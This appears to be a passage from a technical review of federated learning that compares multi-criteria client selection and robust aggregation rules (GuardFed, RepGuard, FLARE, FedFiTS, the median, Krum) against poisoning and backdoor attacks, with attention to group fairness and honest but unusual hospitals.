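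The equality fails for a product. Suppose the federation values a model by accuracy times fairness value. The previous global model is worth 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, and the model with all three updates is worth 0.80 × 0.83 = 0.664, a gain of 10.4 points. The Shapley values for this product are 1.01 for A, 3.26 for B and 6.13 for C. Multiplying the separate scores gives −20, 3 and 12, which do not even add up to a gain. If an update changes accuracy $p$ by $\Delta p$ and fairness $f$ by $\Delta f$, the product changes by

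$$f\,\Delta p + p\,\Delta f + \Delta p\,\Delta f$$

An update's effect on the product of accuracy and fairness depends on how accurate and fair the model already was, and the separate scores no longer contain that information.

Minimum scores fail for a similar reason. Suppose a model counts for its gain in accuracy only if its fairness value is at least 80, its value before the round, and otherwise counts as 0. The only coalition whose model falls below this minimum is A alone, at 74. The Shapley values become 2.67 for A, 4.17 for B and 3.17 for C. A loses almost half its original score but still gets some credit, because the model remains fair enough whenever B or C also takes part. If the server instead applied a minimum of 0 to each client's own fairness score, it would exclude A, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 77%. To protect the finished model, a federation should set the minimum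 for the model. A minimum for each client makes more sense as a rule about who may join.

### Who sets the weights

In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the server sets the weights to suit the task, and the customer who wants the model sets the budget and the minimum resources. A consortium of hospitals has no such customer, and its members have an interest in the outcome. On the rescaled scores, A ranks above C whenever performance has more than half the weight, so A has a reason to argue for more weight on performance, and C for more weight on fairness. The members could reduce this problem by agreeing on the weights before anyone sees the scores. The patients whom group fairness protects would still have no say, since they aren't members of the consortium.

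Members may also disagree for reasons other than self-interest. *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* (2025) describes federations in which clients attach different weights to the same objectives. One response is to train a somewhat different model for each client. This lets members keep their own preferences during training, but it doesn't help them divide a shared payment.

As Edalatpanah explains, the meaning of weights depends on the rule that uses them, so asking members how important each score is in general is a poor way to choose them. In a weighted sum, the weights set how much of one score can be traded for another. It is more useful to ask members how many points of accuracy they would give up to reduce the parity gap by one point. If the answer is two, the raw weights should be one third for performance and two thirds for fairness, which gives −1 for A, 1.67 for B and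 4.67 for C.

The choice of criteria also implicitly weights what they measure. If Zhang and colleagues' server adds its eleven scores without weighting them, a client's equipment and connection account for seven elevenths of the total. Equal weights on Pejo's four criteria would give half the total weight to reliability and resilience, which partly measure the same thing.

### What existing selection systems measure

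*Multi-Criterion Client Selection for Efficient Federated Learning* (Tahir and Ali, 2024) uses PROMETHEE in a system called FedPROM. The system compares clients on hardware (such as processor, memory and battery), network conditions and data quality. Data quality combines the size of the client's dataset with the accuracy of its model on a central test set. The server selects the clients with the highest net flows, within a budget.

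An experiment with 100 simulated clients, each holding 50 to 1,000 images, compared FedPROM with four simpler ways of choosing clients. The table shows how long each method took to reach two levels of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Training stopped after 30 rounds.

| Selection method | Time to 50% accuracy | Rounds | Time to 65% accuracy | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
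| Random | 516 s | 12 | Not reached | – |
| Cheapest clients | 842 s | 13 | 1,714 s | 28 |
| Best-equipped clients | 206 s | 15 | Not reached | – |
| Clients with high local loss | 415 s | 13 | 886 s | 25 |
| FedPROM | 245 s | 9 | 422 s | 20 |

Choosing clients by equipment alone reached 50% faster but never reached 65%. FedPROM took less than half as long as the next-best method to reach 65%, which supports considering data as well as hardware. The experiment can't show how much PROMETHEE contributed, because Tahir and Ali did not compare it with a weighted sum of the same criteria. They don't report the weights or thresholds. Their printed formula uses the absolute difference between two clients, so each client would be preferred to the other equally and every net flow would be zero. The standard method uses the signed difference, and their program presumably did too.

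Of the four criteria, FedPROM covers only performance, and it measures the accuracy of the client's own model instead of the client's effect on the global model. It includes reliability only as a dependable connection, and it omits group fairness and resilience. Ranking clients one at a time also does not account for overlap in their data, so the top ten could all hold similar images.

*SecureFedPROM* adds a security check to the same approach. Attribute-based access control first determines whether a client may take part, based on properties such as its role or device. PROMETHEE then ranks the clients on several criteria, including trustworthiness. The access check is a minimum requirement, so a powerful computer can't make up for missing authorisation. However, an authorised hospital could still send poisoned updates. Neither authorisation nor computing power indicates how a client affects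 the model's group fairness or its handling of noisy and altered inputs.

*Optimized and Adaptive Federated Learning for Straggler-Resilient Device Selection* (Banerjee, Vu and Bhuyan) describes its system, Fed-MOODS, as Pareto-based. Fed-MOODS ranks devices by available processing capacity, memory and bandwidth, starts training with the best and gradually adds the rest. On non-IID handwritten digits, it trained 1.8 times as fast as FedAvg with random selection. It does not score devices on performance, fairness, reliability or resilience, and it assumes that every device is trustworthy and stays active throughout.

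Their worked example uses a rule that differs from Pareto ranking. For each resource, it counts how many other devices a device beats, and then adds the three counts:

| Device | Processing | Memory | Bandwidth | Total count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 56 | 25 | 7 |
| 2 | 99 | 76 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 82 | 81 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 56 | 60 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 70 | 61 | 2.5 | 3 |

Devices 1, 2 and 3 are all Pareto-optimal because each is best at something, but device 2 has a higher total count than the other two. Adding counts is equivalent to adding ranks with equal weights, so device 1's smallest memory can be offset by its highest bandwidth. The total also doesn't reflect the size of each lead, so a bandwidth of 25 earns only one more point than a bandwidth of 10.

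Methods that include group fairness also cover only part of the list. *Fair Client Selection in Federated Learning* chooses clients by balancing local fairness measures against accuracy. *TrustFed* (Badar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2024) searches for Pareto-optimal trade-offs between group fairness and balanced accuracy, which gives each outcome equal weight however rare it is. It compares training settings rather than clients. The server adjusts the learning rate and the strength of a fairness penalty that every client uses, without considering reliability or resilience. TrustFed also estimates the global gap by averaging the clients' local gaps, weighted by client size. In the earlier example where both local gaps were zero, it would miss the pooled gap of 0.48, an error that no combination rule applied afterwards could correct.

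## Do combined scores protect a model better than single ones?

An attacker that passes one check may fail another. Trivedi and colleagues tested Fairis, which weights participants by fairness. On the Taiwan Credit dataset, one attacker kept its accuracy almost unchanged but still lost much of its weight for being unfair. On the Adult dataset, Fairis gave one attacker slightly more than an equal share, but that attacker's accuracy fell by 0.238, which would have been easy to notice. A server that checked both accuracy and fairness could have caught both attackers.

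Showing that combined scores work in practice is harder, because a system that combines scores usually differs in other ways from the systems it is compared with.

### How GuardFed scores an update

*GuardFed*, published in November 2025, combines measures of performance and group fairness into one trust score. The server starts with a small clean dataset (1% of the original training data in the experiments) and adds synthetic records equal to another 4%. It generates them with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that represents each column's distribution separately from the correlations between columns. The server converts each value to its rank in the column, so an age higher than 84% of the sample becomes 0.84, and then to the matching point on a bell curve, here about 1. It measures how the converted columns vary together, draws new rows with the same correlations, and converts them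 back into ordinary records.

The server then trains a reference model on these root data. To keep the model from learning existing disparities, it gives each record the weight

$$w = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a, y)}$$

where $a$ is the person's group and $y$ the correct answer. Suppose the data describe 60 men and 40 women, and 24 of the men and 6 of the women have high incomes. If income were unrelated to sex, 18 men and 12 women would have high incomes. Each high-earning man therefore gets a weight of 18/24 = 0.75, and each high-earning woman gets 12/6 = 2.

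When a client's update arrives, the server calculates two numbers. The deviation index, Dev, uses the same formula as FLTrust's trust score to compare the client's update with the reference model's, so despite the name, a high value is good. The fairness index, Fair, is the equal-opportunity gap of the client's model on the root data, so a high value is bad. The server measures this gap itself, whereas Fairis relies on clients to report theirs. The trust score is

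$$\text{Trust} = \text{Dev} \times e^{-\tau\,\text{Fair}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how much unfairness counts. With $\tau = 5$, a client with Dev = 0.8 and Fair = 0.3 scores 0.18. A client with Dev = 0.4 and Fair = 0.05 scores 0.31, although its update agrees only half as well with the reference. With $\tau = 1$ the order reverses, and the scores are 0.59 and 0.38.

The exponential formula has no tolerance zone, although the researchers chose it so that the score would tolerate small lapses and punish severe ones. At $\tau = 5$, every additional 0.05 in the gap, including the first, cuts the score by 22%.

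The server accepts every update whose trust score exceeds a threshold and averages the accepted updates equally, so a client that barely passes has as much influence as the highest-scoring one. With a threshold of 0.25 and $\tau = 5$, it would reject the first client above and accept the second. The paper doesn't give the threshold or the value of $\tau$ used in the main tests.

### Attacking accuracy and fairness together

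The researchers tested GuardFed on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether US criminal defendants will reoffend. The sensitive attribute was sex in Adult and race in COMPAS. The server selected 20 of 100 clients per round, and 20% of clients were attackers. One attack falsified the sensitive attribute in the attackers' training data, and another altered their updates to lower accuracy. In a joint attack, either every attacker did both or the attackers split into two groups, one for each attack.

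The comparison included a hybrid of two existing defences. FairGuard (Sheng, Yang and Bao, 2025) first selects clients by grouping their models according to their behaviour on randomly generated data. FLTrust then weights the selected clients. All the methods in the comparison also used the fairness reweighting described above.

These are the results on Adult when clients had similar data. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then the equal-opportunity gap.

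| Rule | No attack | Fairness attack | Accuracy attack | Joint attack, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.1 / 0.018 | 81.8 / 0.216 | 76.6 / 0.001 | 78.4 / 0.018 |
| Median | 82.6 / 0.028 | 82.7 / 0.072 | 83.2 / 0.018 | 83.4 / 0.020 |
| FLTrust | 82.4 / 0.274 | 82.6 / 0.309 | 82.6 / 0.298 | 81.8 / 0.214 |
| FairGuard, then FLTrust | 82.7 / 0.313 | 81.4 / 0.442 | 82.8 / 0.341 | 82.0 / 0.265 |
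| GuardFed | 83.7 / 0.022 | 83.8 / 0.004 | 83.8 / 0.053 | 83.7 / 0.051 |

These are the results on COMPAS when clients had less similar data:

| Rule | No attack | Fairness attack | Accuracy attack | Joint attack, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 65.5 / 0.152 | 64.9 / 0.409 | 53.3 / 0.021 | 54.6 / 0.034 |
| Median | 65.7 / 0.194 | 65.4 / 0.139 | 65.4 / 0.262 | 65.3 / 0.258 |
| FLTrust | 64.6 / 0.200 | 63.6 / 0.196 | 64.6 / 0.240 | 63.2 / 0.217 |
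| FairGuard, then FLTrust | 64.2 / 0.167 | 63.8 / 0.154 | 64.8 / 0.280 | 63.7 / 0.239 |
| GuardFed | 66.1 / 0.047 | 65.2 / 0.004 | 65.6 / 0.055 | 65.8 / 0.055 |

FedAvg's smallest fairness gaps under attack don't count as successes. A model that gives everyone the same answer has a gap of zero, so the researchers counted a fairness result only if accuracy was above 60% on COMPAS or 80% on Adult. These thresholds rule out results like FairFed's under several attacks on COMPAS, where its accuracy was exactly 50% and its gap exactly zero.

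GuardFed did clearly better than the other rules on COMPAS. It kept its accuracy under every attack, and its gap never exceeded 0.055, while the smallest valid gap for any other rule in the table was 0.139. The evidence is weaker on Adult when clients had similar data. The median, which uses neither root data nor a fairness score, had a smaller gap than GuardFed under the accuracy attack and the split attack, and its accuracy was within a point of GuardFed's. When the clients on Adult had less similar data, GuardFed's gap was smaller than the median's in every test, but only by 0.003 under the split attack (0.015 compared with 0.018).

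In all four combinations of dataset and data split, GuardFed's gap was smaller under the fairness attack than with no attack. This is hard to explain, because a defence that removed every attacker should only restore the unattacked result. The falsified records may have happened to offset a bias already in the data, or the gaps may vary by a few hundredths from run to run. The tables don't include error margins, which would help to decide between these explanations.

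### Why chaining two defences failed

Chaining FairGuard and FLTrust, which in theory cover each other's weaknesses, kept accuracy but made the model no fairer than FLTrust alone did. On Adult with similar clients, the combination was less fair than FLTrust in every test. FairGuard alone reduced the damage from the fairness attack, but the accuracy attack lowered its accuracy to 76.3% on Adult with similar clients. FLTrust alone kept accuracy above 81% throughout.

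This is probably because FLTrust was unfair to begin with. On Adult, with similar clients and no attack, its gap was 0.274, compared with 0.018 for FedAvg. FairGuard can remove suspicious clients before FLTrust sets the weights, but it can't correct bias that FLTrust introduces afterwards.

The paper doesn't establish where that bias came from. When clients have similar data and nobody is attacking, their trust scores should be nearly equal, so FLTrust should average them much as FedAvg does. FLTrust also rescales every update to the length of the server's own update. This changes how far the model moves in each round and may have left it at a different stage of training.

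The failure is therefore evidence against this specific chain. A chain of FairGuard and the median might have done much better on Adult, where the median was fair, but the researchers did not test it. They reported that GuardFed's gap was about one tenth of the hybrid's. Under the joint attacks, it was about a quarter of the hybrid's on COMPAS and between 2% and 19% on Adult.

The hybrid's parity gaps need particular caution. On Adult, nine of the ten match FLTrust's to three decimal places, although the accuracies and equal-opportunity gaps differ. Two different models would rarely match this closely by chance, so a copying error seems likely.

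Separate rules can also work against each other. *FUSE* (2026) studies a form of federated learning that seeks similar accuracy across clients rather than group fairness. This method multiplies each client's update by the client's loss raised to a power $q$. With $q = 2$, the factor is 4 for an honest client with a loss of 2 and 0.25 for one with a loss of 0.5. A filter based only on update length could mistake the first client for an attacker. *FUSE* instead uses a small trusted dataset to estimate the mix of classes behind each update.

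### How much the fairness index contributes

GuardFed has advantages over FLTrust besides its fairness index. It trains its reference model to be fair, and it averages the accepted updates equally without rescaling them. Comparing GuardFed with an otherwise identical version in which $\tau = 0$ would show what the index adds. The researchers did not report that comparison, but they did vary $\tau$ from 0.1 to 50 on Adult with less similar clients.

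Raising $\tau$ narrowed the equal-opportunity gap and lowered accuracy. At $\tau = 50$, with attackers split between the two aims, the model broke down completely. This may be because the formula leaves a client with a gap of only 0.05 with 8% of its score at that setting, so the server will reject almost every client unless it also lowers its threshold.

At the low end of the range, $\tau = 0.1$, a client with a gap of 0.30 loses only 3% of its score, so the fairness index has almost no effect on who is accepted. Yet the researchers describe the changes in accuracy and fairness across a wide range of $\tau$ as marginal. If so, GuardFed stayed reasonably fair with almost no help from its fairness index, and the reference model and the equal averaging may be mostly responsible.

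### Where the GuardFed results may not carry over

The root data came from the same source as the clients' data. A hospital consortium would have to collect its own. Synthetic records would not make up for a poor sample, because the copula can only reproduce patterns in the real records. If a small group is missing from the original 1%, it will be missing from the synthetic 4% too. More root data also helped under the split attack on Adult, where increasing it from 4% to 10% of the dataset reduced the gap from about 0.07 to 0.01.

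The clients also differed less than the term "non-IID" suggests. Researchers often divide data with a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter makes the division more uneven. The tests with less similar clients used a parameter of 5, while Pejo used 0.5. A client with very unusual data would probably agree less with the reference model and get a lower score.

GuardFed held up well with more attackers. With up to half of the clients malicious, accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points, and the gap peaked at about 0.08 on Adult and 0.05 on COMPAS. But the tests used existing attacks, and none was adapted to keep an update's trust score just above the threshold. This matters because cosine similarity ignores length and GuardFed, unlike FLTrust, doesn't limit the length of the updates it accepts.

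The researchers point out that they used only tabular data and sensitive attributes with two values. Five age groups, for example, would give ten pairwise gaps, and the server would need a rule for combining them into one fairness index.

### A combined score under stricter conditions

*When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) tests another combined score, used in a method called RepGuard, and addresses several of these weaknesses. Tusar and Sazid kept the root data separate from the clients' data, repeated each test with six random seeds, and included an attacker that tried to evade the score. RepGuard compares each client's model with one the server trains on root data. The trust score is a weighted sum of how similarly the two models represent the root data internally, how similar their outputs are, and how accurate the client's model is. With ten clients and up to two attackers,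 the server keeps the six highest scorers and mixes in its own update.

The task was to recognise types of malicious network traffic. The attackers sent damaging updates and tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model classify attack traffic as harmless if it carried a particular marker. Macro-F1 averages the F1 score over classes, so rare types of attack count as much as common traffic.

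| Measure | FedAvg | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.296 | 0.626 | 0.683 |
| Backdoor success, strong marker | 95% | 93% | 97% |
| Backdoor success, weak marker | 40% | 23% | 10% |
| Backdoor success, moderate marker, very uneven data | 100% | 86% | 48% |

RepGuard produced a better classifier than FLTrust and made weaker backdoors less likely to work, but no method stopped a strong one on this dataset. On another dataset of network traffic, FLTrust reduced the success rate of a strong backdoor from almost 100% to 59% and the best version of RepGuard reduced it to 40%, though the difference between the two defences was not statistically significant. In a separate test, a check that used the attacker's exact marker reduced RepGuard's backdoor success rate from 49% to 12%. A real server would not know the marker, so published defences that depend on this knowledge will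 look much stronger than they are.

The attacker that tried to evade RepGuard did no better than an ordinary one, succeeding 39% of the time compared with 40%. Tusar and Sazid suggest that a model can't easily match honest behaviour while carrying the backdoor.

Part of RepGuard's advantage may come from mixing in the server's own update rather than from its three-part score. When the researchers removed this step, backdoor success rose from 49% to 71%, a larger change than any other component produced, although the results varied widely between seeds. FLTrust doesn't mix in the server's update, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

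The repeated runs also changed some conclusions. RepGuard's backdoor success rate on very uneven data rose from 36% after three seeds to 48% after six, and an apparently significant advantage on another dataset disappeared. The GuardFed tables have no error margins, so some of their differences might also disappear with more runs.

### Removing one part of a score at a time

Younesi and colleagues provide more direct evidence for combining signals, because they removed parts of their reputation system, FLARE, and measured the effect. FLARE's score combines how consistent an update is with the client's earlier ones, how far it is from the other updates in the round, and how regularly and promptly the client takes part. Each round, the server gives more weight to the parts of the score that best separate previously suspicious clients from the rest.

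The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers sent random noise as their updates:

| Version of FLARE | 5% attackers | 30% attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Without consistency over time | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| Without distance from other updates | 86.9% | 79.4% |
| Without participation and response time | 89.9% | 82.4% |
| Without multi-dimensional scoring | 85.8% | 77.6% |
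| Without reduced weights for suspicious clients | 83.5% | 76.7% |

Every part of FLARE improved accuracy. With 30% attackers, multi-dimensional scoring added 7.5 points, and using the score to gradually reduce suspicious clients' weights added 8.4. Small differences in this comparison are less convincing, because removing the noise that FLARE adds to protect privacy also lowered accuracy by about 2 points, although such noise normally makes a model less accurate.

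Combining signals did not help against ALIE, an attack in which colluding clients keep their updates statistically close to honest ones. On CIFAR-10, loss rose from 1.49 without an attack to 3.85, and F1 fell from 0.855 to 0.293. The paper presents F1 as a measure of how well the server detected attackers, but the figures may describe the model's own predictions, since there are no attackers to detect without an attack. Two of the score's three parts measure an update's direction or its distance from other updates, and the third measures only attendance and timing. An update that looks ordinary can therefore score well on all three.

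### FedFiTS: size and fit

FedFiTS, the healthcare system by Kahenga and colleagues, selects clients by a weighted sum of dataset share and an angle that reflects accuracy and loss. Each client tests both the global model and its own trained model on local data. The angle can be written as

$$\theta_k = \arctan\frac{GA_k + LA_k}{GL_k + LL_k}$$

where $GA_k$ and $GL_k$ are the global model's accuracy and loss, and $LA_k$ and $LL_k$ are those of the client's model. (The paper's printed version pairs the terms differently and has no value for some inputs, but its diagram shows this angle.) With accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90 and losses of 0.6 and 0.4, the angle is 1.04 radians.

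All clients train at first. The server then keeps those whose score is at least $(1 - \beta)$ times the average, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and an average of 0.50, the cut-off is 0.45. The selected team trains until a set number of rounds has passed or its performance has declined for several rounds in a row. The server then reassesses all clients.

The researchers compared FedFiTS with FedAvg on handwritten digits, and with two ways of selecting clients on chest X-rays for pneumonia. These are the accuracies in the largest federations they tested:

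| Test | Method | No attack | Poisoning | Loss due to poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 200 clients | FedAvg | 95.9% | 93.2% | 2.7 points |
| Digits, 200 clients | FedFiTS | 98.9% | 98.1% | 0.8 points |
| X-rays, 156 clients | Random selection | 94.6% | 91.3% | 3.3 points |
| X-rays, 156 clients | Clients with high local loss | 95.0% | 91.3% | 3.7 points |
| X-rays, 156 clients | FedFiTS | 96.8% | 94.0% | 2.8 points |

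FedFiTS was the most accurate method in both tests, but it had much of that lead even without an attack. On the X-rays, poisoning lowered its accuracy almost as much as it lowered that of random selection. None of the other methods tested was designed to resist poisoning, so the tests don't show whether FedFiTS protects a model better than the median or Krum would.

Kahenga and colleagues also compared a combined score with its separate parts when some clients had compromised data. Training went best with equal weights and a cut-off of $\beta = 0.1$. Using only performance left out small but potentially useful datasets, and using only size kept selecting the same large clients. However, both single-part versions used a stricter cut-off ($\beta = 0.01$), so the choice of score was not the only difference. Equal weights with a looser cut-off ($\beta = 0.5$) let in more compromised clients and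 gave worse results. The cut-off may therefore matter as much as combining the scores.

The paper describes more criteria, including diversity and how up to date a client's update is, but its scoring formula contains only dataset share and the angle. For fairness, it reports the percentage of clients selected at least once, which was 45% for FedAvg and up to 82% for FedFiTS. This measures only whether clients are included, and a model that includes every hospital could still perform worse for women than for men.

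### Whether any system combines all four criteria

No published system appears to combine performance, group fairness, reliability and resilience in one decision about a client. Pejo measures all four but doesn't combine them or use them to defend a model.

| System | Performance | Group fairness | Reliability | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GuardFed* | Agreement with a reference model | Gap of the client's model | – | Tested on poisoned updates |
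| RepGuard (Tusar and Sazid) | Accuracy and agreement on root data | – | – | Tested on poisoned updates and backdoors |
| FLARE (Younesi and colleagues) | – | – | Client's attendance and response times | Unusual updates |
| FedFiTS (Kahenga and colleagues) | Accuracy and loss on the client's data | – | – | Tested on poisoning |
| Pejo (no combined score) | Effect on global accuracy | Effect on the global parity gap | Effect on stability under noise | Effect on resistance to altered inputs |

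GuardFed comes closest among the systems that make a decision, but it doesn't check whether a client makes the model more fragile to noisy or altered inputs. It already runs every client's model on the root data, so a noise test would take little more than a second pass over noisy copies of that data. Testing against deliberate alterations would take far more computation, since Pejo's attack needed 40 steps per input on Adult and CIFAR-10.

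## When does protection against bad updates penalise honest clients?

Most robust aggregation rules reject or shrink updates that lie far from the rest, and an honest hospital with unusual patients sends such an update. Hospital D in the earlier five-hospital example was honest, but Krum gave it a score of 38 while A, B and C scored 7 or less, and FLTrust gave it only 8% of the weight.

*Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (Rance and Svoboda, 2025) reduces the problem to six clients and a model that learns the logical function OR, whose answer is 1 if either of two inputs is 1. Five clients hold only the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1). The sixth holds (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the model can learn the answer to (0, 1) only from that client. With plain averaging, the model gets every answer right. With Krum or the trimmed mean, the server treats the sixth client as malicious, and the model is right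 on 92% of the combined data but only 50% of the sixth client's data.

The researchers argue that no filter can avoid this by examining updates alone. If the correct answer to (0, 1) were 0, the sixth client's labels would be wrong and its update would be poisoned, but the server would receive the same numbers, so the filter would have to make the same decision. To tell the two cases apart, the server needs outside information, such as root data that include the input (0, 1).

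The effect was much smaller on the Adult census data, split at random among ten clients. Without any attack, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon records grew by 0.53 points under Krum and 1.95 under the trimmed mean. A third defence, based on privacy noise, widened the gap by 51.72 points. But the resulting model was only 75.7% accurate, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone, so it may have failed to learn.

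Some designers avoid this problem by assuming that every participant is honest. *LEAN* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models across clients with poor connections, does this so that the server doesn't have to tell attackers from unusual honest clients.

### Limits that no aggregation rule can avoid

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove how much differences between honest clients weaken any defence. They describe those differences with two numbers, $G$ and $B$:

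$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L_H \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla L_H \rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest clients, $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient of client $i$'s loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and $\nabla L_H$ is the honest average. $G$ covers disagreement that remains even when the average gradient is zero. $B$ covers disagreement that grows with the average gradient. With $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, an algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ only if

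$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \varepsilon \ge \frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,(n - 2f - B^2 f)}$$

where $\mu$ is a lower limit on how sharply the average loss curves. If $B$ is 0, a defence can in principle withstand any minority of attackers. If $B$ is 1, it can withstand less than a third, and if $B$ is 2, less than a sixth, so six hospitals would have no guarantee against even one attacker. The unavoidable error also grows before that point. With six hospitals and one attacker, raising $B^2$ from 0 to 3 makes the lower limit four times as large.

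The proof uses two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose hospital 1's data appear to favour a value of 10 for some parameter, the data of hospitals 2 to 6 appear to favour 0, and each hospital's loss is the squared distance from its preferred value. In the first situation, hospital 1 is honest and hospital 6 is an attacker imitating hospitals 2 to 5, so the best value for the five honest hospitals is 2. In the second, hospital 1 is the attacker, so the best value is 0. Whatever value the server chooses will be at least 1 away from the best value in one of the two situations.

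These limits describe the worst case, and real attacks may do less damage. In one test, seven honest workers each held a single, different data point, and the model still learned the task under a robust rule despite three attackers.

More training doesn't remove the problem. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024), the error bound for robust averaging includes a term that grows with the share of attackers and the differences between honest clients, and that doesn't shrink with more rounds. Sampling few clients per round adds another risk. If 10% of clients are malicious and the server picks one client at random each round, the chance of picking no attacker in 100 rounds is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%.

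### An audit on real hospital data

Researchers usually test defences on benchmark datasets that they split artificially among 20 to 100 clients. Malkani's audit, published in November 2026, instead uses three medical datasets from FLamby, a benchmark that keeps records divided by where they came from.

| Dataset | Sites | Largest site's share of data | Smallest site's share | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
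| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 40.9% | Switzerland, 6.2% | Accuracy |
| Breast cancer survival (TCGA) | 6 regions | US Northeast, 28.6% | Canada, 4.6% | C-index |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 6 centres | Centre 0, 53.4% | Centre 5, 1.9% | Balanced accuracy |

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model puts in the right order of survival. Balanced accuracy here gives each type of lesion equal weight.

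Malkani compared eight rules: plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, centered clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum (which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best) and Bulyan. Most rules had one version that treated sites equally and another that weighted them by their number of records. Every site and every pair of sites took a turn as the attacker. The audit took 54,214 training runs, mostly with 20 random seeds per configuration. Bulyan was ruled out immediately because it needs at least seven clients to tolerate one attacker.

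In the first set of runs, the server was set to defend against one attacker, but every site was honest, so any loss of accuracy came from the defence itself. The table shows some of the results for rules that treat sites equally. A site's influence is its actual share of the merged update divided by an equal share, so 1 means that the site gets neither extra nor reduced weight.

| Rule | Heart: accuracy | Switzerland's influence | Skin: balanced accuracy | Centre 0's influence |
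|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9% | 1 | 49.6% | 1 |
| Median | 72.8% | 0.49 | 44.3% | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8% | 0.49 | 46.5% | 0.63 |
| Geometric median | 70.1% | 0.66 | 44.2% | 0.43 |
| Centered clipping | 73.4% | 0.64 | 49.4% | 0.83 |

The rules discounted the smallest hospital on the heart data but the largest centre on the skin data. In both cases, that site's updates were farthest from those of the other sites. A distance-based rule can therefore discount a hospital even if it has a large dataset.

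The two discounts also differ in severity relative to each client's share of the data. Switzerland's influence was 0.49 times an equal share (25% among four hospitals), which left it with about 12% of the total influence, still twice its share of the patients. Centre 0's influence was 0.48 times an equal share, which left it with about 8% of the total, although it held more than half of the images.

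Losing influence does not always harm a client. On the heart data, the median raised average accuracy and improved results at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%. On the skin data, the median lowered balanced accuracy at the worst-served centre from 43.8% to 37.1%. The smallest skin centre gained because the rules gave it more than an equal share of influence. Its own accuracy rose from 76.6% under plain averaging to 91.3% under the geometric median.

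Krum made the worst choice on the breast cancer data, where it picked the Canadian client, which had 40 patients, 4.4 times as often as it would have under equal selection. The C-index fell from 82.0 to 69.0.

A defence can also make honest hospitals more vulnerable to a subtle attack. Malkani tested an attack that stays within the normal spread of honest updates. On the heart data, it lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under the median, but by only 0.3 under plain averaging. Small changes barely move an average, but the median depends on the order of the values, and with four hospitals a single modest value can change which values are in the middle.

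### How one hospital can determine a weighted median

Weighting the median by data would reverse Centre 0's loss of influence, but Centre 0 alone would then determine the result. To find a weighted median, the server sorts the clients' values for a parameter and adds up the weights until they reach 50%. Suppose Centre 0 sends 0.9 and the other five centres all send values between 0.1 and 0.3. The five have only 46.6% of the weight, so the running total passes 50% at Centre 0, and the median is 0.9. The median is Centre 0's value for every other parameter too, wherever that value falls in the order.

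The server therefore discards everything that the other five centres learned, even when nobody is attacking. Centre 1's own accuracy was 43.1% under the weighted median, compared with 74.3% under the weighted average. Malkani found that the five smaller centres would lose at most 0.7 points by leaving such a federation. Under other rules, a skin centre that left could lose up to 42 points on its own patients.

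If Centre 0 attacks, the weighted median adopts its malicious update in full. In this case, balanced accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. The weighted geometric median has the same flaw. Weighted centered clipping still takes every centre's update into account when all the centres are honest, but it also fails when Centre 0 attacks.

Malkani recommends ignoring each site's share of the data when filtering updates. The weighted version of the trimmed mean first removes extreme values, counting each site once, and then weights the rest by size. This limited the damage from Centre 0's attack to 3.0 points. However, when every site was honest, its accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 54.8% for the weighted average.

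### Separating lost data from attack damage

When a large hospital turns malicious, the federation loses its honest data as well as receiving its harmful updates. To separate the two effects, Malkani trained a matching model without that hospital. Total damage then splits into two parts:

$$M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{clean}} = (M_{\text{absent}} - M_{\text{clean}}) + (M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{absent}})$$

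Here $M$ is the model's result on the remaining honest sites. The first bracket is the harm from the missing data, and the second is the harm from the attack. To keep the comparison exact, the excluded hospital still drew its random numbers in every round, so the other hospitals trained on the same batches of records in nearly all the runs.

These are the results for the unweighted median, in percentage points:

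| Attacker | Loss from missing data | Attack damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (heart) | −19.1 | +0.3 | −18.8 |
| Hungary (heart) | −17.6 | −1.6 | −19.2 |
| US Northeast (breast cancer) | −4.4 | −3.6 | −8.0 |
| Centre 0 (skin) | −7.5 | −3.8 | −11.3 |

When Centre 0 attacked, the median lost 11.3 points, but it would have lost 7.5 of those if Centre 0 had only left. The total drop is therefore not enough to show that the median failed. Under the weighted median, the attack itself caused a loss of 25.1 points, which was a real failure of the rule.

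The loss from missing data also shows how much harm a false accusation would do, since excluding an honest hospital removes the same data. But the loss depends on the aggregation rule as well as the data. Without Cleveland, the median lost 19.1 points, while the unweighted average lost 8.2 and the weighted average 1.9. Much of the median's loss must therefore come from how it combines the three remaining hospitals.

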